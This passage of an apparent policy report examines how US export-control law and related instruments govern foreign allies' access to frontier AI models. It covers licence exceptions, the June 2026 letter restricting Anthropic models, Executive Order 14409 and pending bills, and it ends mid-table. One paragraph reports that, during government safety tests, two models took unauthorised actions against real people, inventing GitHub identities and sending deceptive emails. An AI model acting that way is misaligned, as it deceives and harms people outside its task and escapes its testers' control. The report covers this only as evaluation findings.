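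BIS also exempted two kinds of closed model that might otherwise have been controlled. The first was any closed model trained with less computation than the minimum needed to match the best open-weight model. BIS's press release described these as closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if they were above 10^26 operations. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved. The second was a closed model built on an open one, which was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if a company used 5 × 10^25 operations to adapt an open model that had taken 3 × 10^26, the result would have been exempt because the extra training was less than 25 per cent of the total.

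The entry also applied to developers in allied countries, because a new "foreign direct product" rule made models trained abroad on controlled American chips subject to the EAR if they met the same specifications. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France would have needed US permission, or an exception, to send the weights to customers in Brazil.

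Licence Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only exception that applied to the weights. It was open to recipients if both they and their ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies and partners. Ten of these were EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. When no exception covered chips for these recipients, BIS would review the licence application with a presumption of approval. For weights, eligible recipients needed no application, while recipients headquartered anywhere else faced a presumption of denial.

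All the G7 countries were on the list, but 17 EU members were not. One of these was Poland, which is also in NATO but was treated the same as Brazil.

Whether a company could receive model weights depended on where it was headquartered. The location of the office or data centre receiving them mattered only if it was in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. A German company could therefore have received weights at its data centre in São Paulo, while a Brazilian company could not have received them at its office in Berlin. This suited American cloud companies, which could deploy a model on their own servers in most of the world. BIS also warned cloud providers to look out for customers in allied countries whose parent companies were based elsewhere, because giving such a customer a newly trained model could give the parent access to the weights.

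Before using AIA, the exporter had to ensure that the weights would be stored in a facility with specified security measures. These covered the protection of chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and the vetting and conduct of staff. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to implement them, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. The exporter judged whether the facility met the requirements, without needing US government approval first, and would have been liable for a wrong judgement.

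### One model sent to Japan and Brazil

Suppose a Californian developer has trained a closed model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. A common estimate of training computation for a model of the standard kind multiplies the two numbers together and then by six:

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations

The model's training compute is three times the threshold, and the model is better than any open one, so its weights would have fallen under 4E091. That entry applied worldwide, so the developer would have needed a licence or an exception for every destination.

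If a company headquartered in Osaka wants a copy of a model's weights for its own data centre there, the developer checks where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether the building, network and staff meet the security measures. If everything qualifies, the developer can send the weights that day under License Exception AIA. If the data centre does not meet the security measures, the developer cannot use the exception until the company fixes the problem.

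A company headquartered in São Paulo that wanted the same thing couldn't use AIA, even if its data centre was just as secure, and no other exception covered weights. The developer would have to apply for a licence, wait up to 90 days, or longer, and overcome a presumption of denial. The developer would probably do better to put the weights in an American cloud company's data centre in Brazil, which AIA allowed, and let the Brazilian company use the model remotely.

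| Recipient of the weights | Under the 2025 rule | Under a letter like the June directive | Under the rules of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquartered in Osaka | No licence, if the facility is secure enough | Individual licence | No licence |
| Company headquartered in São Paulo | Individual licence, with a presumption of denial | Individual licence | No licence |

The last column assumes that no other list entry covers the weights and that neither company is a restricted user. In the middle column, where a letter replaces a published rule, the company in Osaka loses all the advantage that Japan's status as an ally gave it over the one in São Paulo.

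### How the exemption disappeared

The rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce them and planned to replace the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

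In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's press release on the Diffusion Rule. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the release had in practice suspended the rule's licence requirements and eligibility for its exceptions. GAO concluded that the release was therefore itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, but this finding did not reinstate the Diffusion Rule.

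BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, through the same rule that restricted the renting of chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The 2026 rule removed the control on model weights (4E091) and several licence exceptions but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the exception for chip manufacturing. Without 4E091, licence exception AIA no longer has any controlled weights to exempt.

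Allies lost nothing in May 2025, because Commerce dropped the licence requirement together with the exemption. They would be worse off if a future administration removed an exception but kept the requirement. A press release probably couldn't remove an exception, since exporters could still rely on the published text. But the Export Administration Regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the public comment period that most agencies must hold before changing a rule. A published exception is safer than a letter mainly because BIS has to change it publicly and for everyone.

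The Diffusion Rule is good evidence that BIS can draft a workable exemption for allied recipients of model weights, and that BIS thought it needed no new law to do so. It does not show how such an exemption would perform, because no developer ever had to decide under the rule whether a foreign data centre was secure enough, and BIS never had to check one.

Exemptions based on where a company is headquartered have continued since the earlier rule ended. The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Brazil and four Asian countries, but exempts US-headquartered buyers if the exporter files reports. BIS could write a similar exemption for companies from allied countries, also conditional on reporting.

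### The letter of 26 June 2026

Lutnick used a much quicker method in June, when his second letter to Anthropic exempted the organisations named in an annex from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he had determined that safeguards were in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access" the model. The letter's trusted partners were named organisations, whereas AIA covered any qualifying company from a listed country.

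The Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions without the other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences and need no formal sign-off from State, Defense or Energy (S&P Global, 2026). The June directive had gone out without such a review. An official who can impose a requirement by letter can also exempt people from it, which explains how Commerce produced an exemption within two weeks of daily talks with the company.

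The conditions applied to Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Neither Axios nor Semafor, which both quoted the letter, reported any duty on the listed organisations. A letter could easily impose such duties, for instance by exempting a partner only while it keeps the model on approved systems. Enforcing them is harder, because the letter is addressed to the developer, which would have to police its own customers.

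Lutnick released Mythos 5 first and left Fable 5 under control, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic knew who used Mythos 5 and could match its customers against a list. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, and an annex could not list everyone who might subscribe. An exemption by name therefore works for agencies, banks and utilities that want a restricted model, but it does not help a Canadian lawyer or French start-up that depends on the public one.

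The organisations on the June list were American, but the form of the letter did not require that. Lutnick exempted exports, reexports and transfers to everyone listed in the annex, so he could have added the UK AI Security Institute or a Japanese grid operator. The wording would need more care for foreign groups, because an exemption for an organisation and its "foreign national employees" leaves it unclear whether contractors or separately incorporated subsidiaries are covered.

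An exemption of this kind is also the easiest to withdraw. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that all other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice". An ally on the list would not be a party to the letter and might never see it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that heard Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone.

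The exemption lasted four days before Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode shows that Commerce can exempt named partners quickly, but it provides little evidence of whether such a list would remain workable over months as new models came out and new members joined.

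### Strategic Trade Authorization

BIS already has a general exception for allies, Licence Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). Since 2011, it has let exporters send many listed items to 37 countries without applying for a licence. These countries include all of the United States' G7 partners and 25 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, which AIA left out. A second, smaller group, including Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, can receive a narrower range of items.

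The exporter tells the recipient how the item is classified and, before shipping, gets a signed statement from the recipient. In it, the recipient acknowledges the terms, agrees not to pass the item on in breach of the EAR, and promises to produce records if the US government asks. Both sides keep the paperwork. BIS doesn't vet the recipient, so a first shipment can leave as soon as the statement is signed.

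STA has no use for model weights today because they are on no control list and there is no license requirement for it to remove. If BIS created a new entry for weights, it would have to decide whether to allow STA. It did not allow STA for the former entry, 4E091, where AIA was the only exception for weights, probably because STA sets no standard for how the recipient stores the item. That is tolerable for a machine tool, which has to be physically removed to be stolen, but weights can be copied in an afternoon and a later inspection can't recover the copy.

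BIS could add a storage standard to the entry and otherwise leave STA as it is. Opening the exception to some civil drones recently took seven months. President Trump ordered an easing of drone exports in June 2025, and BIS made the drones eligible for STA in January 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. That is slower than issuing a letter, and drones already had a settled place on the control list, but the change covers every eligible exporter.

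Countries can also move between groups. In July 2026 BIS published a rule giving the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment under the EAR. BIS also warned in its November rule that it might downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion of the new chip restrictions. An ally that relies on STA for models could in principle lose it because of a dispute over chips.

### Validated end users

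A country's status is an imprecise basis for deciding who can keep model weights safe. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS and the other departments instead examine an individual foreign organisation once, and exporters may then send it specified items repeatedly without licences. BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule divided the data-centre version into universal status, for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and national status, which covered sites in one country.

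According to Perkins Coie, an applicant under the 2025 version of the validated end user programme had to attest to the full security measures and accept rules on customer vetting, acceptable use, audits and reports. It also had to disclose dealings with governments or militaries in arms-embargoed countries. The EAR would list approved companies and their addresses. A universal validated end user had to give BIS 180 days' notice before adding a data centre. One from an allied country could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any single country outside the allied group.

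An interagency committee decides on applications and removals. Under the programme's general rules, it has 30 days to decide on a complete application and must be unanimous to approve it. It can remove a participant by majority vote. An applicant would need far longer than 30 days to gather the evidence for a large data centre.

The programme covered chips and never weights, so BIS would have to extend it. For an allied testing institute or a national cloud provider, the extension would solve the problem of models changing faster than licences, because approval covers an organisation and a class of items. If the class were "weights above a published threshold", the existing approval would cover a new model from the day of its release.

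BIS has already withdrawn the status from allied companies. At the end of 2025, it removed three facilities in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix from the programme. Both companies are from South Korea, a treaty ally that had also been on the AIA list. BIS gave them about four months' notice, compared with the one evening that Anthropic's customers had in June. The four months were enough for the companies to negotiate other arrangements.

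### A published threshold in place of company letters

All of these exceptions apply only to controlled items, and there has been no controlled item for models since November. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create one in a holding category called 0Y521, once the government has worked out which technical features concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence, instead of finding out by letter as they do now.

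BIS set up the 0Y521 series in 2012 to control items not yet on the control list, either because they would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that marks the type of item, such as D for software and E for technology. Commerce decides with Defense and State which items to add. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent place on the list.

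BIS has used the series for AI before. In January 2020 it assigned the classification 0D521 to a type of software that trains neural networks to identify objects in satellite and aerial images, and it renewed the entry a year later. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada. BIS published a description of the software's functions, so any company could check whether its own product was covered.

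A 0Y521 entry would not by itself exempt allies from licensing. Almost no licence exceptions apply to the series by default, so BIS would have to name an exception for allies in the entry or copy AIA's terms into it. BIS can do this in the same document that creates the entry, which makes the series a quick way to set up the arrangement. The one-year limit is also useful because fixed thresholds become outdated. The 10^26 threshold, for example, was above every model in existence when BIS set it in January 2025.

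The threshold is also hard to choose because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a threshold based on training computation, or on what the model can do without safeguards, would catch both. Lutnick could treat them differently on 26 June because he named products. A published entry could distinguish them only if BIS defined the controlled item to include its safeguards, and BIS would then have to specify how good a classifier needs to be. The entry would cover remote users of the public product only if remote use is an export, which is doubtful.

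With a published threshold, the Secretary could still override an allied exemption under 0Y521 by sending a letter about a particular model. Allies would be protected only to the extent that officials had less reason to send one.

### What Australia and the United Kingdom did to qualify

Since 1 September 2024, the United States has allowed many military goods and much technical data to move among itself, Australia and the United Kingdom without State Department licences. It did so under AUKUS, the security partnership the three countries announced in September 2021. The exemption is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, so it doesn't cover AI models that fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but it does show what the United States asks for in return for a broad exemption.

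In December 2023, Congress set the terms of an arms-export licensing exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, the US partners in AUKUS. The State Department had to certify that each country's export controls were comparable to the American ones and that the country had given the United States a similar exemption. In April 2024, the department told Congress that it couldn't yet do so. It certified both countries that August, almost three years after AUKUS began.

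Australia had to change its law substantially. It already controlled exports of sensitive technology from its territory, but not the release of that technology to foreigners inside Australia or most onward supply between foreign countries. An act passed in 2024 made it a crime to do either without a permit, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but exempted supplies to the United Kingdom and the United States. In effect, Australia copied the American rules on deemed exports and reexports. Universities had worried about the effect on laboratories that employ foreign researchers, and the act exempts fundamental research.

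The United Kingdom made fewer legal changes because it already had export controls and the National Security Act 2023, which makes it a crime to pass protected information to foreign powers. It also issued an open general licence that lets British exporters send eligible items to approved users in the other two countries.

The exemption applies only if both parties to a transfer are authorised users and the goods stay within the three countries. British and Australian companies must enrol and pass checks to become authorised users. Exporters still need a licence or another exemption for technologies on the State Department's excluded list, which includes items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles.

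In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of its own list-based licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, treating them nearly the same as Canada. The change did not require an act of Congress, and exporters did not have to check a new list of authorised users. If model weights returned to the control list, BIS could leave chosen allies out of the licence requirement in the same way, so exports to them would not need a licence exception. Recipients would then not have to meet a standard for storing the weights unless BIS imposed one separately.

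The EAR also contain a reciprocal exception, Licence Exception Implemented Export Controls, for countries with comparable controls of their own. BIS introduced it in September 2024 together with controls on certain semiconductor, quantum and additive-manufacturing items. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought it was probably meant to strengthen coordination with key partners. The exception gives allies a reason to adopt matching controls, since restricting the same item gains them access to it.

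Under a reciprocal exception for frontier models, an ally would have to control the export of weights from its territory and their release to foreign nationals within it. This requirement makes sense when a British agency will hold a copy of the weights, because a leak from London would damage the United States as much as one from San Francisco. It makes far less sense when a French bank only sends prompts, because France would be passing a law against re-exporting weights that its companies don't hold.

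## Legal routes outside export-control law

The administration can withdraw any exemption it writes into the export rules, so an ally that wants a firmer promise has to look outside those rules. The options are an executive order, an agreement between the two governments, an act of Congress, or a contract between a developer and a foreign customer. All of these can help an ally while no licence requirement is in force. If Commerce imposes one, as Lutnick did in June, only an act of Congress can reliably remove it against the administration's wishes.

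| Instrument | Whom it binds | Effect on a licence requirement already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies | None, unless the President orders Commerce to lift the requirement |
| Voluntary framework | No developer is legally obliged to join | None |
| Memorandum between governments | Usually neither government, in law | None until Commerce acts |
| Executive agreement | The United States, under international law | Normally none until Commerce acts |
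| Treaty | The United States, and sometimes its courts directly | Could override the requirement, but usually needs an act of Congress |
| Act of Congress | Commerce, developers and the courts | Can remove the requirement |
| Private contract | The developer and its customer | None |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the June directive. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the threshold is secret.

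The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Under the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as a review before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March and officials use the full 30 days, the partners get it on 31 March. The order doesn't limit how much longer everyone else waits for the public launch. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with a draft from May, which allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

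This route could be much quicker than licensing for an ally on the partner list. One review of each model covers all partners, whereas BIS can take 90 days or more to review each license application.

The order does not say that trusted partners must be American. Trump wrote that early access was meant to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but he did not specify which country's infrastructure. He did specify American beneficiaries in a separate section on American systems, where he asked agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable AI tools. A British grid operator could therefore qualify as a trusted partner if officials agreed.

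However, it could not enforce its place. Trump's executive order directs federal agencies and includes the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

Another clause limits licensing less than it appears to. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only stops agencies from using that section as a source of licensing power. Elsewhere in the order, he preserved agencies' existing legal authority, including Commerce's under ECRA. Lutnick relied on ECRA and the EAR ten days later, so his directive did not breach the order, though it conflicted with its tone.

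ECRA gives the power to control exports to the President, and the Commerce Secretary exercises it on his behalf. The President could therefore order Commerce not to require licences for users in named countries. Commerce would have to lift any existing requirement to comply, and the same president or the next one could revoke the order at any time.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold, but the White House did not publish the unclassified parts either. The official said that their being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

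Officials went through the framework with more than ten companies the next day. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Gao (2026) reported that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may have been less complete than the White House suggested.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meeting. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. The framework excludes open models, so it doesn't restrict allies that download them. Officials asked companies to submit models for testing that were as close as possible to the planned release version. This makes the tests more informative,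 but a problem found that late is more likely to delay partners' access.

During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

These precautions apply to the review itself. Trump's order had called for such protections, covering confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, because developers would be trusting officials with very valuable unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. None of the leaked terms covers what a foreign agency must do to receive a model, though officials could reasonably expect similar precautions.

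The framework's effect on allies remains unclear. In early July the Financial Times reported that the talks were meant to clarify who could access advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). A month later, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework by 10 September.

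In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could be worse for an ally than being left off the partner list, because it could also stop developers from making their own arrangements with that ally, such as letting AISI test a model early.

### The argument that this is licensing in practice

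In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary only in name. He argues that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but thinks the steps together amount to one.

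His main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

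Conner infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, although a company might also accept a 12-day delay to keep a large customer happy or because it shared the government's concerns. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. According to Gao, she describes "soft compliance," in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

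*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted how much government machinery it created.

According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary and presented it as a balance between American leadership in AI and the protection of critical infrastructure. The White House can also point to the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Its position is legally correct, since a developer that declines the review breaks no rule in the order. The Congressional Research Service listed refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the scheme.

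In September the administration again chose a non-statutory instrument, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called this a continuation of self-regulation. By early December, however, a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

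Conner's description is fair for the most capable closed models, because Commerce can back any White House request with a letter. Anthropic's experience also shows that cooperating with a review gives limited protection, since the US government tested Fable 5 before launch and Lutnick still restricted it. A foreign customer should not assume that going through the 30 days makes a model safe from a licence requirement.

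In some respects, informal permission is worse for an ally than a licence. BIS has a timetable for licensing decisions and must give reasons for a refusal, but the White House has published no equivalent. The foreign Glasswing partners still waiting for Mythos 5 in July had no application to track or decision to contest.

Conner worries about favouritism as well as delay. He imagines officials secretly naming one American political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other. Officials could do the same to foreign governments, such as by dropping a ministry from the list during a trade dispute. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration exercises this power without published rules or a check by Congress or the courts.

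### Agreements between governments

An ally could instead seek a commitment directly from the US government. The least binding form is a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do, usually without creating legal obligations. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without a Senate vote, but the President needs authority for it from the Constitution, a statute or an existing treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

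A US memorandum promising Japanese agencies access to frontier models would not give a developer a defence for ignoring another Commerce letter like the June directive, so the developer would probably cut the agencies off. Japan could protest that the United States had broken its word. If the promise were in an executive agreement, the letter would put the United States in breach of a legal obligation to Japan, but the developer would still normally need a licence or exemption from Commerce before it could restore access.

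The chip agreement that Commerce made with Qatar in November 2026 has the same dependence. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department "agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for US-operated data centres in Qatar.

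The deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access and requires checks on customers' identities. BIS, which is part of Commerce, monitors compliance with these conditions. Commerce promised to use its licensing power in Qatar's favour if the conditions are met, up to a fixed number of chips, but did not exempt Qatar from export controls. The agreement works because Commerce both made the promise and controls the exports.

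A similar deal for models would need different terms. Limiting the number of copies makes little sense for remote users, who receive none. A list of particular models would soon be out of date, so the terms would have to cover a class of models, including future ones. The promise would also be less secure, because a developer can end remote access to a model within hours, whereas chips already delivered to Qatar would still be there if relations worsened in 2028.

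Another difference is that an ally doesn't currently need Commerce to authorise remote use of a model. A deal signed now could only promise how Commerce would act if it imposed a new requirement. For instance, Commerce might agree to consult the ally first or to exempt its agencies from any letter imposing the requirement. Such a promise would be useful, but Commerce would still have to write the exemption then.

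A treaty is the only kind of agreement that could, in principle, remove a licence requirement without action by the Commerce Department. A self-executing treaty, which US courts apply without further legislation, can override an earlier conflicting statute.

The Senate has resisted using treaties in this way for defence trade. In 2007 the United States signed treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia to let many defence items move between approved organisations without individual licences. The Senate did not consent until 2010, and declared that the treaties were not self-executing. Congress passed a separate act to implement them, and the State Department wrote the exemptions into its own regulations. The British treaty took effect in 2012, almost five years after the two governments signed it.

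### The bills before Congress

Congress can bar Commerce from requiring a licence for a particular country or use. As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator within Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The paper mentions no exemption for allies in any of the proposals.

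| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main power over release | Likely effect on a foreign user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan has revised the July bill | Government can block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Loses access if the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Waits for approval along with American users |
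| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Gets no access to a blocked model |

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". A public approval process might still be better for allies if the regulator had to publish its criteria and decisions. The SAFE AI Act would intervene most directly in the companies, placing government evaluators inside them to test models before internal or external use. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

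The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). BIS used the same number in the AI Diffusion Rule but applied it only to closed models.

A frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to. These definitions depend on the size of the training run and the developer's business, not the nationality of its users. They seem broad enough to include a French developer that sells to American customers, so the new regulator could cover an ally's companies without the ally gaining any right to American models.

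The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's models, including those it used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. With that power, Lutnick would not have needed export law to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. That could make officials less likely to single out foreigners simply because export control is the tool they have. But allies would still lose access whenever an order took a model off the market.

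Unless the final text of a bill also limited ECRA, Commerce's new regulator could approve a model for release, and BIS, also part of Commerce, could then require a licence before foreigners used it. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar Commerce from requiring an export licence for verified users in listed countries, perhaps with an exception if the Secretary publishes evidence about a particular user. Congress did something comparable for Australia and the United Kingdom when it set the terms of their exemption from arms-export licensing.

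The legislative debate touched on international access. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that devoted one of its four titles to research, development and international cooperation. A provision on allied access would fit in that title.

Conner proposes safeguards that would help allies even without an exemption. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. He also wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts them. Congress could also overrule the restriction. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so they would cover is-informed letters too.

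There is also a legal reason to involve Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for AI models. The argument relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The paper predates the June directive, but a developer could use the same doctrine to challenge another worldwide letter, arguing that Congress never clearly gave Commerce control over who may use a model.

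Mark and Scher expect an approval law to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. They think the amendment probably protects text that people create with models but not the weights. The precedents are unsettled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court held in 1996 that his software was speech, but the appeal left no binding ruling, so the case offers little support to an ally that wants weights.

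None of these proposals is likely to help soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, including the Remote Access Security Act. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Trahan and Schiff may find it easier to advance their bills if they reintroduce them, but President Trump could veto the bills.

### Contracts with developers

Most foreign users already rely on a contract with the developer or with a cloud company that hosts its models. The contract can include more detailed commitments than a government would normally offer, for example on price, data handling and notice before the developer retires a model. It can also include access to successor models, so the parties do not have to renegotiate every few months. In return, the developer can require the customer to verify its staff and report misuse.

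The contract does not bind the US government, so the developer cannot use it as a defence for continuing the service without a required licence. American contract law generally excuses a party that a government order prevents from performing, unless the contract makes that party bear the risk. Under ordinary contract terms, a French bank that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June would therefore have had a weak claim for damages.

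It could negotiate for something more practical, such as a refund, help moving to another supplier, or automatic transfer to a model the order doesn't cover. Automatic transfer would have worked in June, because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

A stronger clause would require the developer to place a copy of the weights with an escrow agent in Paris, who would release it to the bank if the developer cut off access. The developer would have to export the weights in advance, while it could still do so without a licence. But a letter like the June directive would also cover transfers within France, so the agent would need a licence to give the bank the weights when the clause was meant to take effect. The developer would also lose much of its control over the model, which few developers would accept for an ordinary customer.

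A contract may not be enough to secure access to a restricted model, even when no licence is required. OpenAI shared the names of its GPT-5.6 preview partners with the government. Gao reports that officials had to approve each partner, although OpenAI mentioned only sharing the names. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos Preview at the government's request, even though no licence requirement applied to that model either.

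## Deciding who counts as a trusted partner

A foreign customer may need officials in Washington to accept it by name even where the law requires no licence. A scheme for allies has to settle whom officials can accept and on what grounds. The term "trusted partner" does little to answer these questions. At the G7 it referred to countries, while Lutnick used it for the organisations listed in his letter of 26 June. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 does not define it, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes.

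### Countries, agencies, companies or teams

If the United States approved Japan as a whole, every organisation based there could use a restricted model at once. No official would have to examine them individually, so a bad recipient could go unnoticed. South Korea was on the AI Diffusion Rule's list of allies, so a test based only on country would have let in the telecommunications company there that officials suspected of ties to China.

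Country lists also treat neighbours differently, as the Diffusion Rule did with Germany and Poland. But that list was public, so the Polish government could at least object to its placement.

Agencies are easier to trust, because a government answers for each one and can require security clearances for its staff. If the United States admitted one testing institute and one cyber-defence agency from each of the other six G7 countries, officials would make only 12 decisions. But agencies don't run most hospitals, banks or power grids, so they would have to look for flaws in systems that others run and pass on the results.

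A reliable agency can also have accidents. AISI reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The models invented identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

Companies own much of the code that needs fixing, but checking them one at a time is slow. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, two months after the programme began. At 150 every two months, reaching 100,000 would take more than a century. Company-by-company selection also favours large firms, which can afford compliance staff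 and lobbyists in Washington.

Admitting a named team limits access to people whose identities the developer knows. But somebody has to update the list whenever an engineer joins or leaves, and a small hospital may have no security team to name.

| Unit | Speed | Risk of a leak | Fairness between allies |
|---|---|---|---|
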